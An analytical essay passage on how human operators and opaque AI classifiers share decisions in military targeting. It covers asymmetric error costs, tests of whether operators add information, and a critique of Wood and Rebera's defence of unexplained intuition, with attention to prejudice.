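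In the newer analysis, results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. This association does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it suggests trying the same in targeting. The software could search the pictures while the operator finds out whether anyone knows the man, instead of both judging the same blurred face.

Average accuracy can be misleading when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a reviewer of the 36,700 invented matches rejects 60% of the wrong ones but also 30% of the right ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 74% to 67%, but the number of wrong attacks falls from 9,700 to 3,880. If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, the reviewer cuts the total harm by about half.

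An army can test whether its operators add information that the software lacks by asking for their answers before they see the machine's, then comparing matches that had the same score. Suppose that 740 of 1,000 such matches prove right, and that an operator had objected to 200 of them. If 100 of those 200 are right, compared with 640 of the other 800, the objections add information that the score lacks. If about 74% are right in both groups, the objections add none.

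In 2023, Rohan Alur and colleagues used a related test and found that emergency doctors' decisions about patients with internal bleeding contained information that a standard risk score lacked.

An army seldom learns which real matches were right, so staff could mix test cases with known answers into the operators' work, including look-alikes and pictures from bad angles. Telling operators the answers soon afterwards would also give them the feedback that builds skill. Staff would have to keep the test cases out of the system that authorises real strikes.

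### Hunches that nobody can explain

Some operators who object to a classifier's output cannot say why. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) offers a philosophical defence of relying on such judgement when using opaque systems, in which nobody can see how the inputs lead to the outputs. Most software trained on large data sets is opaque in this sense.

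Wood and Rebera argue that users need practical judgement because they can't check such a system's reasoning. Practical judgement is a trained sense of what matters in a situation, and nobody can fully write it down as rules. A program might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason to spare him, for example that he is bathing. Wood and Rebera also think operators can get to know an opaque system much as a handler gets to know an animal, and learn to notice when it is close to its limits.

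If judgement is a limited supply that fatigue and stress can use up, commanders should avoid opaque systems unless they would otherwise run out of judgement before making all their important decisions. By this reasoning, a commander who delegates tasks to one but still has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day has delegated too much. This is a useful warning against trying to decide everything personally during a crisis. But a commander who plans to finish the day with almost no judgement left will be poorly prepared if the enemy attacks in the evening.

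The argument is most convincing when the target's identity is certain and the commander has to decide whether attacking him is right. It is weaker when the question is who he is. Wood and Rebera reason that if people could turn their insight into rules, engineers could and probably would have put those rules into the software. But software learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down complete rules. Operators also need feedback on when a system was wrong to get to know it, and in targeting they rarely receive it.

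Unexplained hunches can also reflect prejudice. An operator may feel that a man is dangerous because of his beard, his clothes or his ethnicity, and mistake the feeling for experience. Kahneman and Klein point out that people can't tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one by how it feels. Suppose 60% of the fighters in a district and 50% of the other men have beards. If a man has a 3% chance of being a fighter, seeing that he has a beard should raise it only to about 3.6%, but a frightened operator may feel far surer.

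Wood and Rebera discuss several biases, including confirmation bias and automation bias, but not prejudice. They say superiors should take these decisions away from people who lack the character or judgement to make them. This depends on the superior having better judgement than the subordinate, but prejudice or anger can affect a whole unit. The officer B. described the atmosphere around the early use of Lavender as vindictive.

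Formulas sometimes reduce prejudice. Kahneman and Klein say that using formulas to decide personal loans has made the decisions fairer by race and gender. But a classifier can learn prejudice from its training data and apply it to thousands of people. Testers can check for this by running the classifier on pictures of different groups and counting its mistakes on each. To test an operator the same way, they would need a long record of that person's judgements.

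An unexplained feeling that a man is hostile should not start an attack, because it is very unlikely to be reliable enough, but an unexplained feeling that he is innocent can justify a pause when waiting would do little harm. Prejudice can affect these pauses too. If operators hesitate only over men who remind them of their own relatives, men from other groups will suffer more of the mistaken strikes, so staff should compare how often operators object to strikes on men from each group.

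A colleague can use the pause to ask what the operator noticed. The nurses couldn't explain their judgements either until researchers asked them about particular babies. An operator might realise that the man on the screen is using his right hand, but the wanted man lost his right hand in an explosion. The commander can check the file for that injury. If the operator can only say that the man has a kind face, the commander has much less reason to keep waiting.
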